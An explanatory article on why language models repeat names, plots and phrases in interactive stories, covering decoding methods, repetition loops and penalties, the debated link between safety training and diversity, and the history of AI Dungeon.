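# Repetition and sameness in interactive stories written by language models, and the trade-off with safety

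## How language models tell interactive stories, and what counts as sameness

Interactive storytelling is fiction in which a person's input each turn decides what the narrator tells next. Text games have worked this way for decades. *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei et al., 2025) divides the classic ones by whether the player types commands, chooses from a list, or clicks links in the text. Human authors wrote the passages of these games in advance, so a player who repeated the same choices read much the same words. Large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, instead write the passages during play. AI Dungeon (2019) is an early example of a game that uses one. *A Survey on LLMs for Story Generation* (Teleki, Bengali et al., 2025) calls works of this general kind adaptive stories, because their text has no final form and varies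 with the reader's input.

Language models keep repeating the same names, plots, moods and phrases in interactive stories, both within one session and across players, even though a story composed on the spot could be different every time. The cause is disputed. A popular explanation is that companies train models to be safe and lose variety as a result. Other proposed causes are the models' tendency to choose likely words, training on people's preferences in general, and the texts developers chose for training. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a model produces a reply to a player's sentence.

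### From probabilities to a page of story

In an invented example, a player types that she walks into the harbour inn and asks who saw the black ship come in. The model writes that rain taps at the shutters and an old woman by the fire puts down her cup and says, "I did. No lights, and nobody at the wheel." The player asks the woman's name, and the model's next passage begins, "My name is Mara."

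The model produced that answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models, the list had 32,000 entries, and the 1.56 trillion words of training text came to 2.81 trillion tokens, as Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues report in *LaMDA* (2022). Given all the text so far, a model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. Suppose that after "My name is" the probabilities are 50% for Mara, 20% for Ysolde, 15% for Bridget and 10% for Anneke, with the last 5% spread evenly over a thousand other tokens that mostly make no sense there. (The figures are made up, and they treat each name as a single token.)

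Decoding is the procedure that picks words from these probabilities. The simplest version is greedy search, which *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes as adding the most probable token to the text and then predicting again. Under greedy search, every player who reaches this point meets Mara. Sampling instead chooses each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so about half of the players meet her.

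Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. At 1 it changes nothing. At 0.5 it sharpens them, and Mara's share rises to about 78%. At 2 it flattens them, and Mara's share drops to about 8%, but the thousand stray tokens together climb from 5% to 79%, so the old woman's name will probably be gibberish. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy for this long tail, now usually called top-p. It keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from those. With p at 0.9, the four names survive and the tail is removed. The group grows where a sentence could go many ways and shrinks where only one word fits. Top-p removes bad candidates but adds no new good ones, and Mara is still the most likely name.

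Raising the temperature has had mixed results in reducing sameness. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found no meaningful improvement in stories, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which a higher temperature added more incoherence than novelty. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found that variety clearly increased when they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0. But 0.1 is close to greedy search, so their result probably shows how much variety near-greedy decoding removes, and is little evidence of what happens above the ordinary setting.

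Developers can no longer adjust temperature or top-p on several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, tells developers to remove both settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, the settings have no effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and have been removed for Claude Opus 4.7.

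Once the draw has produced "Mara", the name becomes part of the story's transcript. When the player types her next line, the game typically sends the model the whole transcript again, and the model continues from the end. Apart from any notes the game stores separately, the transcript is the model's only record of the story. It lets the model keep using Mara's name, but it also leads the model to repeat phrases. Holtzman and colleagues, working with OpenAI's GPT-2, found that the vast majority of phrases they tried became more probable with each repetition. If "rain tapped at the shutters" has appeared three times, it is more likely to appear a fourth time than it was to appear a third. In extreme cases, this produces a repetition loop, a stretch of output in which the model repeats a phrase because it has already used it.

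### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given the scene at the inn, it might well write the player's next line, or a forum reader's comment on the story, because documents containing such scenes sometimes continue in those ways. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into a helpful narrator.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with sample answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. After enough examples, it narrates a passage, then stops so the player can make the next move.

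The next stage is preference tuning, which trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model whose scores imitate the raters' choices. The story model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more probable. A penalty discourages the story model from moving far from the reference model, the version it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the story model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The mathematics of both methods can lead them to concentrate probability on a few favoured answers.

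Many current models also go through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program tests whether a sum is right or code runs, but no program can test whether the old woman should have seen the ship. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts creative writing at the unverifiable end of its list of tasks. Training with checkable rewards can still affect stories indirectly, because it changes the model that tells them.

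Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse, avoid or soften harmful content. It is often not a separate step. Janiak and colleagues, for example, included it in preference tuning by combining about 9,700 ordinary instructions with 10,800 examples chosen for safety. This makes the effect of safety training hard to isolate, because comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all the post-training steps.

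*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a large loss of variety after post-training in a small test of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on a sample of real chatbot requests. The base version gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers as the post-trained version, counting answers with the same meaning as one, but the post-trained version scored 5.95 times higher on quality, as judged by another model. Mode collapse is the concentration of outputs on a few answers when many would be acceptable. Jain and colleagues give the example of current models defaulting to rivers when asked repeatedly for a metaphor involving time.

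### Three kinds of sameness

Suppose the player at the inn keeps going for an hour, and in that time rain taps at the shutters of four different buildings and every stranger puts down a cup before speaking. The narration reads the same wherever she goes, which makes the world feel thin. Sameness within one session is the easiest kind to notice because all the evidence is in one transcript.

The next evening she starts a new story in a desert town, and a woman called Mara guards the well. The player cannot see sameness across replays with one model from inside a single story, which may be lively and free of repeats throughout. This sameness takes away her reason to play again. Jain and colleagues describe the bad case as the model returning the same story arc however many times a user asks for a story. OpenAI acknowledges a milder form, noting that its GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases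 across sessions".

Annoyed, she switches to another company's game and meets Mara a third time. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes this sameness across models from one model giving similar answers repeatedly. Thennal and Hatzel compared stories by ten models and by human writers, using prompts from a Reddit writing forum, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. Changing products may therefore not help a player, and strangers may be playing the story she thought was hers.

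Fixing one kind of sameness can leave the others in place. If a game forbids its narrator to reuse phrases from the transcript, the phrase about the shutters won't recur within a session. It can still return the next evening, when the transcript starts empty.

Whether two stories count as the same depends on what is compared. Dhingra cites work in which models wrote stories with different wording but highly redundant plot elements, which a count of shared words would have missed. Jain and colleagues prefer to ask whether a user would find two responses meaningfully different, and call this functional diversity. In a small study with 22 annotators, labels of "same" or "different" matched 90% of the time overall but only 74% of the time for creative writing, the lowest of the seven categories tested. Measures of narrative diversity are therefore somewhat uncertain too.

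Players also want a good deal of sameness. If the old woman is Mara at turn two, she has to be Mara at turn forty, and a cellar she locked must stay locked until somebody opens it. Models are prone to changing things that should stay the same. Teleki, Dong and colleagues, in the extended version of *A Survey on LLMs for Story Generation*, describe long stories in which models drift and contradict earlier details. Characters also need to stay in role. An innkeeper who starts talking like a customer service agent breaks the story, even if the change is original. Thoppilan and colleagues scored LaMDA for role consistency, meaning that a response looks like something a speaker in the assigned role would say.

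Jain and colleagues sort tasks by the kind of variation each one calls for. A question with one correct answer calls for none, a dice roll should vary at random, and a piece of creative writing should vary in features such as plot, genre and setting. In a single turn, a model acting as game master may have to apply the rule for climbing a wet wall exactly as it did last time, roll a fair die, and describe the fall in words the player has not just read. Raising the temperature makes the model's application of the rule more variable as well as its prose. Dhingra calls for variety across users and consistency within one person's conversation. This is only roughly right for stories, because the complaint about the shutters concerns repetition within a single conversation.

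### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers call a response safe in two different senses. Li and colleagues used the word for replies that commit to nothing. They trained models on film subtitles, and the top-ranked reply to both "What are you doing?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". Such a reply fits almost any input, so it conveys little. Asked about the black ship, the old woman at the inn would say that ships come and go. The other sense concerns harm. If the player has the harbourmaster torture a smuggler for the ship's name, a model with safety training may refuse to narrate the scene, or it may replace the torture with a friendly conversation in which the smuggler confesses.

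Thoppilan and colleagues treated the two senses of "safe" separately when they evaluated LaMDA. They worried that scoring it only on whether its replies made sense would reward "playing it safe" with short, boring ones. A mock chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on that test, ahead of some large dialogue models. The researchers therefore also scored replies for being specific and interesting, and measured harm with a separate metric. This separation is sensible because a reply can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. Replying "Ok" to someone who plans to mix two cleaning products is noncommittal but possibly dangerous, while a strange and vivid ghost story may be harmless.

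The causes can differ too. Li and colleagues studied models that had no safety training. They suspected that the blandness came from the training objective, which rewards likely replies, together with the data. In the subtitles they used, 0.45% of the sentences contained "I don't know", a high rate for such a varied collection. Blandness alone is therefore poor evidence that safety training caused it.

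Reports of a trade-off between diversity and safety often fail to separate safety training from the rest of post-training. Dhingra writes that researchers widely attribute the homogenization of creative writing to "alignment and post-training procedures driven by safety objectives". But post-training also teaches format, tone and helpfulness, and any of these could make stories less varied. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* similarly moves from evidence that post-training as a whole reduces variety to the question of how to make AI safe without making everything alike. Other work describes the same gap between base model and assistant as a trade-off between diversity and quality, without invoking safety. Examples are *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), which covers dialogue and creative writing, and *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Jain and colleagues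 doubt even that trade-off, arguing that it may disappear once researchers judge both diversity and quality by standards that suit the task.

Janiak and colleagues measured harm and variety separately in a model with 7 billion parameters. On one set of harmful prompts, the model wrongly complied 91% of the time after supervised fine-tuning alone, 2% after DPO, and 46% after ORPO, a preference method that keeps the supervised objective as part of its training. Overall diversity scores barely differed between methods, though one component, which compares the meanings of whole responses, fell under every method except ORPO. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased variety and left DPO's rate of wrong compliance at about 2%. In this experiment, then, some gains in either safety or variety came without a measurable loss in the other. However, the prompts were instructions, and the results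 may differ for stories. Every preference-tuned model also learned from the ordinary and the safety examples together, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered the score for variety of meaning. Finding out would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included the safety examples.

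## Early chatbots and GPT-2: generic replies and repetition loops

In 2015, researchers built chatbots much as they built translation systems. A neural network read a message, and a search procedure looked for the most probable reply. Li and colleagues trained models of this kind on film subtitles and on 23 million Twitter exchanges. The models often answered "I don't know" because of how they divided probability among the possible replies.

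Most sensible answers to "What is your name?" contain a name, but the names differ, so each answer receives only a small share of the probability. "I don't know" is an odd answer to this question, but it follows questions of every kind and is always worded the same way, so all of its probability falls on one string. In the subtitle model, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert" and −1.58 for "My name is John" (closer to zero is more likely). All the names together may well have been more likely than "I don't know", but the search compared single strings.

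Four stock replies, among them "Oh my god" and "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32% of the model's output on the subtitle data. The model could handle simple messages such as "How are you doing?", but its replies became duller as messages became more complex. This is a problem for fiction, where players seldom write anything as ordinary as that greeting.

### Scoring a reply by how well it fits the question

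*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later account of this work, points out an asymmetry. "I don't know" is a likely reply to most questions, but nobody who sees only the reply could guess the question. Li and colleagues built this into the score they used for choosing a reply:

score = log p(reply | context) − λ log p(reply)

The first term is the old objective. The second penalizes replies that are common whatever the context, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 0, the score is the same as the old objective, and when λ is 1, it is the mutual information between the context and the reply, which is why the method is called maximum mutual information.

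Suppose a player asks the old woman at the inn about the black ship, and the model must choose between "I couldn't say" and "No lights, and nobody at the wheel". In this invented example, the generic reply has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 in general. The specific reply has a probability of 0.005 after the question and 0.0001 in general. Under the old objective, the model picks the generic reply because it is four times as likely after the question. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the model picks the specific reply, which scores −5.30 + 4.61 = −0.69, over the generic one, which scores −3.91 + 2.30 = −1.61. Any λ above about 0.3 would reverse the original choice.

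Subtracting the second term penalises good grammar along with blandness, because fluent sentences are also probable in general, and the models sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. They also tried a second version, which collected a long list of candidate replies from the ordinary model and reranked them using a reverse model that estimated how well each reply predicted the message. This kept the replies grammatical, but it could only move up an interesting reply that was already on the list.

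"A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models" introduced two measures of variety, distinct-1 and distinct-2. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in the output divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the same total. A bot that replies "I don't know" twice has produced six words, three of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. It has produced two different word pairs, "I don't" and "don't know", so its distinct-2 is 0.33.

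On Twitter, reranking raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.051 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. On subtitles, where the penalty on early words worked better, distinct-1 rose from 0.0056 to 0.0184 and distinct-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066. Overlap with human-written replies also rose, so the extra variety did not lower this measure of quality. Human judges preferred the reranked Twitter replies to the standard model's by a small, statistically significant margin, although they had been told to favour specific replies. The replies still fell short of good dialogue. For example, the subtitle model's top answer when asked its name was "Blue!", and its third answer to "How old are you?" was "Long."

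Distinct-n became a common measure of variety, but it is crude. In the Twitter test, an older phrase-based translation system scored 0.098 on distinct-1, almost double the best neural score, but judges liked its replies less. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018), which moved the mutual-information idea from decoding into training, gives the example of "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest", which are different strings but equally useless as answers. A story character who gave many differently worded replies like these would still score well on distinct-n.

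### How GPT-2 got stuck

Li and colleagues considered sampling replies at random but thought it better to find the right objective than to "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". Within four years, random sampling had become the standard remedy. Models were by then writing whole paragraphs, and searching for the most likely text failed more obviously.

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they used beam search, which extends several partial texts at once (here 32) and keeps the most probable ones at each step, the output soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full range of tokens avoided the loop but produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

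They then generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A loop is a phrase that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of a passage.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
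| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The model gave human writing a far lower probability per word than the text beam search found. A better search would not have helped, because the most probable text was itself the problem. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep choosing less predictable words.

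Their remedy was top-p sampling, originally called nucleus sampling. The method adds up probabilities from the most likely token downwards until the total reaches p. At the inn, with p at 0.9, the running total goes 50%, 70%, 85%, 95% and stops after Anneke. The method then divides each remaining probability by 0.95, so that they add up to 1, and draws one name at random. Mara's probability rises from 50% to about 53%.

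Top-k sampling, the main alternative to nucleus sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens. A small k excludes good options when many words would fit, and a large k admits bad ones when only one or two would. Nucleus sampling scored best on a combined measure of human judgement and statistical closeness to human text. However, it did so by bringing the predictability of its output close to that of human text, and rescaling the probabilities of the tokens it keeps makes the most likely name slightly more common than under plain sampling.

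### Why one repeat leads to another

Nucleus sampling made loops rare but did not explain why they happen. To study the cause, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model the same sentence repeated up to a hundred times and recorded the probability of each word in each repetition. The model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" in the first "I love oranges" with its probability in the second.

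A single occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. Almost every further repeat raised it again, until it levelled off. The effect held even for sentences made of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy search writes such sentences, which explains why it is so prone to loops. Sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and can also break a loop by drawing a different word.

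Only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data were consecutive repeats, so the model can't have learned to repeat itself by imitating them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words earlier. Copying is often correct because names and set phrases recur throughout a document, and a model that couldn't copy would not keep calling the old woman Mara.

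*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) traced the shortcut to the training text. Models trained on ordinary data fell into loops and showed the self-reinforcing effect. A model trained on data without repetitive patterns still reused earlier sentences under greedy search but did not fall into loops.

### Training a model not to repeat

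Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective. Standard training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability, but it puts relatively little weight on which token ranks first and never tests the model on a passage it has written. Their model's most likely next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 tokens 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token in human text.

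Unlikelihood training adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over every token c that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. This exception avoids penalizing a correct repeat, such as Mara's name. If the model wrongly gives "rain" a probability of 0.9, the term for "rain" is 2.30; at 0.1 it is 0.11. α sets the strength of the penalty.

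This version reduced repetition by about a third. In a further stage, the model wrote 100-token continuations, and the training penalised tokens that belonged to repeated phrases. After 1,500 updates, the share of duplicate four-word sequences under greedy search had dropped from 44% in the standard model to 6%. With beam search it reached 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Fine-tuning GPT-2 in the same way cut its duplicates from 51% to 4%.

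Crowdworkers found the new model's text more natural than the standard model's in 82% of comparisons. When the standard model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the new model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model in 83% of those comparisons. The case for retraining over sampling is therefore weaker than it looks from the repetition figures alone.

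Xu and colleagues objected that penalising every repeated token also discourages useful repeats. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on artificial passages that repeat one sentence, and teaches it to lower that sentence's probability by a fixed factor with each repeat. They mixed in ordinary text so that the model would still copy names. DITTO reduced loops and improved the quality of the text without raising perplexity.

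Changing either the training objective or the training text was enough on its own to stop the loops, so neither result identifies a sole cause. Safety training and preference tuning can't have caused the loops, because these were base models that had been through neither.

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem if developers kept the standard word-by-word objective. Loops have since become much less common. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that recent frontier chat models largely need no protection against repetition, even under greedy search, and credits advances in training. This doesn't refute the earlier doubt, because chat models go through post-training with other objectives. With loops now less common, the sameness players complain about today is seldom a phrase repeating over and over.

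### Penalties and what they cost

Few people who ran a model could retrain it, so many instead used a fix that works while the model is writing. A model gives every token a raw score before it produces probabilities. *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a model for controllable text, proposed lowering the scores of tokens that had already appeared. The usual form of this repetition penalty today, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), divides positive scores by a number θ and multiplies negative scores by θ. CTRL used a θ of about 1.2 with greedy search.

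Say "rain" has a score of 6 and "wind" has 5.5, which makes "rain" about 1.6 times as likely as "wind". If "rain" has already appeared, a θ of 1.2 lowers its score to 5, which makes "wind" about 1.6 times as likely as "rain".

The strength of this penalty depends on an arbitrary feature of the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged, but the penalty then divides 16 by 1.2 to get 13.3, and "wind", at 15.5, becomes nearly nine times as likely as the repeated word. Penalties that subtract from the score don't have this problem. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) investigated the problem in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that penalties like this one can also corrupt code and other structured output.

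Frequency and presence penalties, which OpenAI's programming interface popularised, do subtract:

new score = old score − α × (times used) − β

The frequency penalty α grows with every use, while the presence penalty β is a fixed amount applied once a token has appeared. Both apply regardless of why a token is repeated. With α at 0.3, a name that has occurred forty times has its score lowered by 12 points, which cuts its odds against an unused name by a factor of about 160,000. A penalty meant to stop a story from repeatedly mentioning rain could therefore also make the model rename the character Mara. Blocking repeated phrases has the same drawback, as Welleck and colleagues noted, because human text repeats some phrases naturally.

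Tuning does not remove the trade-off. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a paper on a Swedish language model of the same name, reports a systematic search over temperature and repetition penalty. With no penalty the model repeated many phrases, and with larger penalties the length of its texts became more erratic. No combination of settings was best on every measure used.

### Min-p: raising the temperature without the gibberish

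Min-p sampling addresses a different problem, the many stray tokens that models produce at high temperature. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) set the cutoff relative to the probability of the most likely token. The method multiplies that probability by a base value such as 0.1, removes every token whose probability is below the result, and samples from the rest.

In the inn example at temperature 2, Mara had 8% of the probability and the thousand stray tokens together had 79%. Top-p with p at 0.9 keeps more than 800 of the stray tokens. Min-p sets the cutoff at 0.8%, which removes all of them because each has only about 0.08%. The four names remain, with Mara at 38% and Anneke at 17%. With min-p, the higher temperature here makes the rarer names more common without making the output unreadable.

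Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-p with a fantasy sentence that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". At temperature 3, min-p kept a range of continuations, including "was", "lasted" and "seemed". In a sentence about rainbows where the next word should be "light", it kept only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also kept "water" and "moisture".

Coherence still falls as the temperature rises. A 7-billion-parameter model using min-p answered 35% of school maths problems correctly at temperature 0.7, 18% at 1.5 and 6% at 2. Such problems are a fair test of whether a chain of sentences holds together. Top-p did far worse, with under 1% correct at 1.5, but a player would notice the drop under either method. Raising min-p's base value restores some coherence but reduces variety.

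Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human raters preferred min-p for both quality and diversity, but *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the evidence. Results on stories also give some reason for doubt. In *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation*, Park, Yang and Jung (2025) generated sets of stories from the same prompts and compared them by embedding similarity. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and one set of prompts, the average similarity was 54 out of 100 for min-p, 47 for top-p and 49 for sampling with only the temperature adjusted. Min-p stories were also the most similar of the three in the other Mistral test. This is probably because min-p only removes candidates, so any added variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes tolerable. Park and colleagues also argue that decoding methods of this sort mostly vary the wording and leave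 the concept and plot unchanged.

### The settings disappear

Many developers of software for open models adopted min-p, and anyone running such a model can still choose a temperature and a cutoff. The newest commercial models often don't allow this. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Sonnet 5 and on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 5. This is stricter than OpenRouter's description, which says the settings have no effect. LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, documents that Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects non-default temperature and top-p.

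Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the settings. According to Schmalbach, a software developer who cites Google's migration guide, requests containing them still go through, so a game could lose its temperature control without any error message. Developers can keep both settings on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off.

Anthropic recommends prompting as the replacement, but prompting had mixed results in an experiment with product descriptions. spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 5 was asked 50 times for the same description of a water bottle, all 50 texts began with "Meet the Kestrel". Adding one sentence asking for originality produced 31 different openings. However, 48% of the new texts contained a new stock phrase, "without a fight", and 20 of the 50 exaggerated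 which cup holders the bottle would fit. In a story, a model that took similar liberties might describe the harbour inn in new words but contradict the fact that the cellar is locked.

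## AI Dungeon, 2019 to 2026

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a program that could act as the dungeon master, the person who narrates and decides what happens. The game ran on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which wrote a scene and then a numbered list of actions for the player to choose from. *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, describes the results as largely incoherent and prone to endless loops.

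In December 2019, Walton released a second version that used the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and let players type whatever they liked. It had 100,000 players within a week. Walton told Harris in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2* (2020) that controlling repetition had taken a decent amount of work. He called it "a big problem with GPT-2 especially at lower temperature". This fits Holtzman and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 looped most when it kept to its most likely words.

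Walton's team later changed the game to send the model the last eight exchanges of the story, plus any facts the player had pinned. The model could repeat a phrase by copying it from those exchanges. But players also kept meeting the same characters in new adventures, where there were no earlier exchanges to copy from.

### Count Grey and the 93 stories

The most famous of these characters was Count Grey. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, a page written by fans, he appeared in unrelated adventures and disrupted the plot with his godlike powers. Kyros, Dr. Kovas and a people called the svelk also recurred. The game also had a stock sentence, "You feel a sudden pain in your chest", which it used to kill the player's character or introduce a plot twist.

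The characters came from stories on ChooseYourStory, a website of branching stories, which Walton used to fine-tune GPT-2 to write like a text adventure. The most detailed account is in *AuroraPurgatio*, by a player named Aurora, who recovered the training file from the game's public code repository in 2021. Count Grey, Kyros, Dr. Kovas and the svelk all appeared in the file's 93 hand-picked stories. Walton had confirmed on Twitter in December 2019 that this was the training data.

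GPT-2 was first trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, in which the word "Count" comes before many different names. In the 93 stories used for fine-tuning, it may come before only one or two. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict those stories, so it makes "Grey" more likely whenever a count appears. Every player used the same fine-tuned model, so they all met Count Grey. Once his name was in the transcript, the model became even more likely to use it again.

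The word "svelk" is the best evidence for this explanation, because a model that had never seen the stories would be unlikely to invent it. 50 Years of Text Games reports that some of the writers at ChooseYourStory also noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in the game. Aurora's own test was weaker, because Aurora typed the names into the game. The model then gave the characters much the same roles as in the file. This shows that the model had learned the stories, but it doesn't show how often the characters appeared unprompted.

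In summer 2020, Latitude, the company Walton had founded with his brother Alan, offered paying subscribers Dragon, a version that ran on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, told Publishers Weekly that it was noticeably more coherent and had a much larger memory (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). But Aurora was still finding the old characters in Dragon in May 2021. Latitude had announced that it fine-tuned Dragon on "AI Dungeon data". If this included adventures that players had generated with GPT-2, Count Grey could have entered the new model from those adventures as well as from the original stories.

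These characters therefore persisted in a much larger model. They came from the training text Walton chose. Safety training and preference tuning can't explain them, because GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models.

### Undo, retry, edit

In *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, Mitchell (2022) examined the player's own repetition. AI Dungeon has buttons for undoing the model's last passage, asking for another version, or editing the text. A player who dislikes the old woman's answer about the black ship can keep pressing Retry until she gets one she likes. Mitchell argues that this makes her more of a co-author than a reader. When a passage surprises her, she can rewrite it to fit what she expected instead of reconsidering her understanding of the story.

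Mitchell contrasts AI Dungeon with Project December, a chat program by the game designer Jason Rohrer that used the same GPT models. Its players bought a character a fixed lifespan and at first could not extend or shorten it. As the time ran out, the character's text broke up and the character "died". Rohrer later let players end a conversation early, but they still could not prolong it. In Mitchell's view, this lack of control made players think about the strangeness of the technology, while AI Dungeon's buttons hid it.

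This is one critic's reading of the two designs, and Mitchell did not measure what players did. The reading suggests that players could make their own stories more predictable, because when they delete whatever doesn't fit their expectations, they also remove it from the transcript the model continues from. TV Tropes mentions players using Undo and Retry to escape every death, which would remove the danger from even a harsh story.

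Retry is also less useful when the model is likely to give only a narrow range of answers. Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences*, the current guide for players, says that the first few retries tend to resemble one another on most models because the game generates them all at the same time. This explanation is puzzling, because independent draws from the same probabilities should vary just as much whether the game makes them together or an hour apart. Unless the game links the draws in some way, the likelier cause is that a few continuations have most of the probability. In that case, Latitude's suggestion to change something small, such as the last word of the story, would help because it changes the probabilities.

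### The filter of April 2021

On 26 April 2021, Latitude began testing a new content filter without telling players. The company said the filter was meant to stop the game from generating sexual content involving minors. Mitchell describes the episode as an attempt to comply with OpenAI's content policies, and TV Tropes also attributes the filter to OpenAI. AI Dungeon already had a safe mode that players could set to strict, moderate or off, but the new filter was separate.

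According to Aurora, the filter used regular expressions, which match patterns of characters regardless of meaning, so it could flag a phrase like "eight-year-old laptop". TV Tropes lists numbers below 18, mentions of children or schools, and the word "melon" among the triggers. References to animals also set it off until Latitude made an exception for them, because the filter was breaking the game's own opening scenes.

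Players posted many examples of the filter's mistakes on Discord and Reddit and gave the game hostile reviews. They also objected to Latitude's staff reading private stories that the filter had flagged. Aurora pointed out that the 93 stories contained the kind of material the filter was supposed to block, so Latitude had trained the model on content it now penalised players for. TV Tropes reports that at the end of July Latitude switched to a classifier, a model trained to judge text. The switch made false alarms harder to predict, and Latitude removed most of the system in October.

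A filter removes some outputs, but it does not by itself make the remaining ones more alike. Suppose a model continues a scene with a storm 50% of the time, a stranger 30% and a fight 20%. If a filter blocks every fight and the game tries again, storms rise to 62.5% and strangers to 37.5%. Variety falls because the fights are gone, but storms still outnumber strangers five to three, and the storms are no more alike than before. Safety training changes the model itself, so it can also alter scenes that no filter would block.

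The filter probably also narrowed what players wrote about, since TV Tropes describes players hurriedly undoing or rewriting innocent passages to avoid a suspension. No published comparison of stories from before and after the filter shows how large this effect was. The timing suggests that the filter was not a major cause of the game's sameness. Walton was already trying to stop loops in 2019, the jokes about Count Grey predate the filter, and Latitude was still trying to reduce repetition nearly two years after removing most of the filter.

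### From two models to a menu

Latitude later stopped relying on OpenAI's models. Griffin, the free model, moved to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (Latitude, *What is Griffin?*). Dragon moved to a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21. In August 2023, Latitude announced a new version of Dragon to address "cliche phrases and repetition problems" (*AI Versions and Updates*, 2023). Latitude reported that the new version did 5–10% better in blind tests and that common phrases had become less frequent, but did not say by how much.

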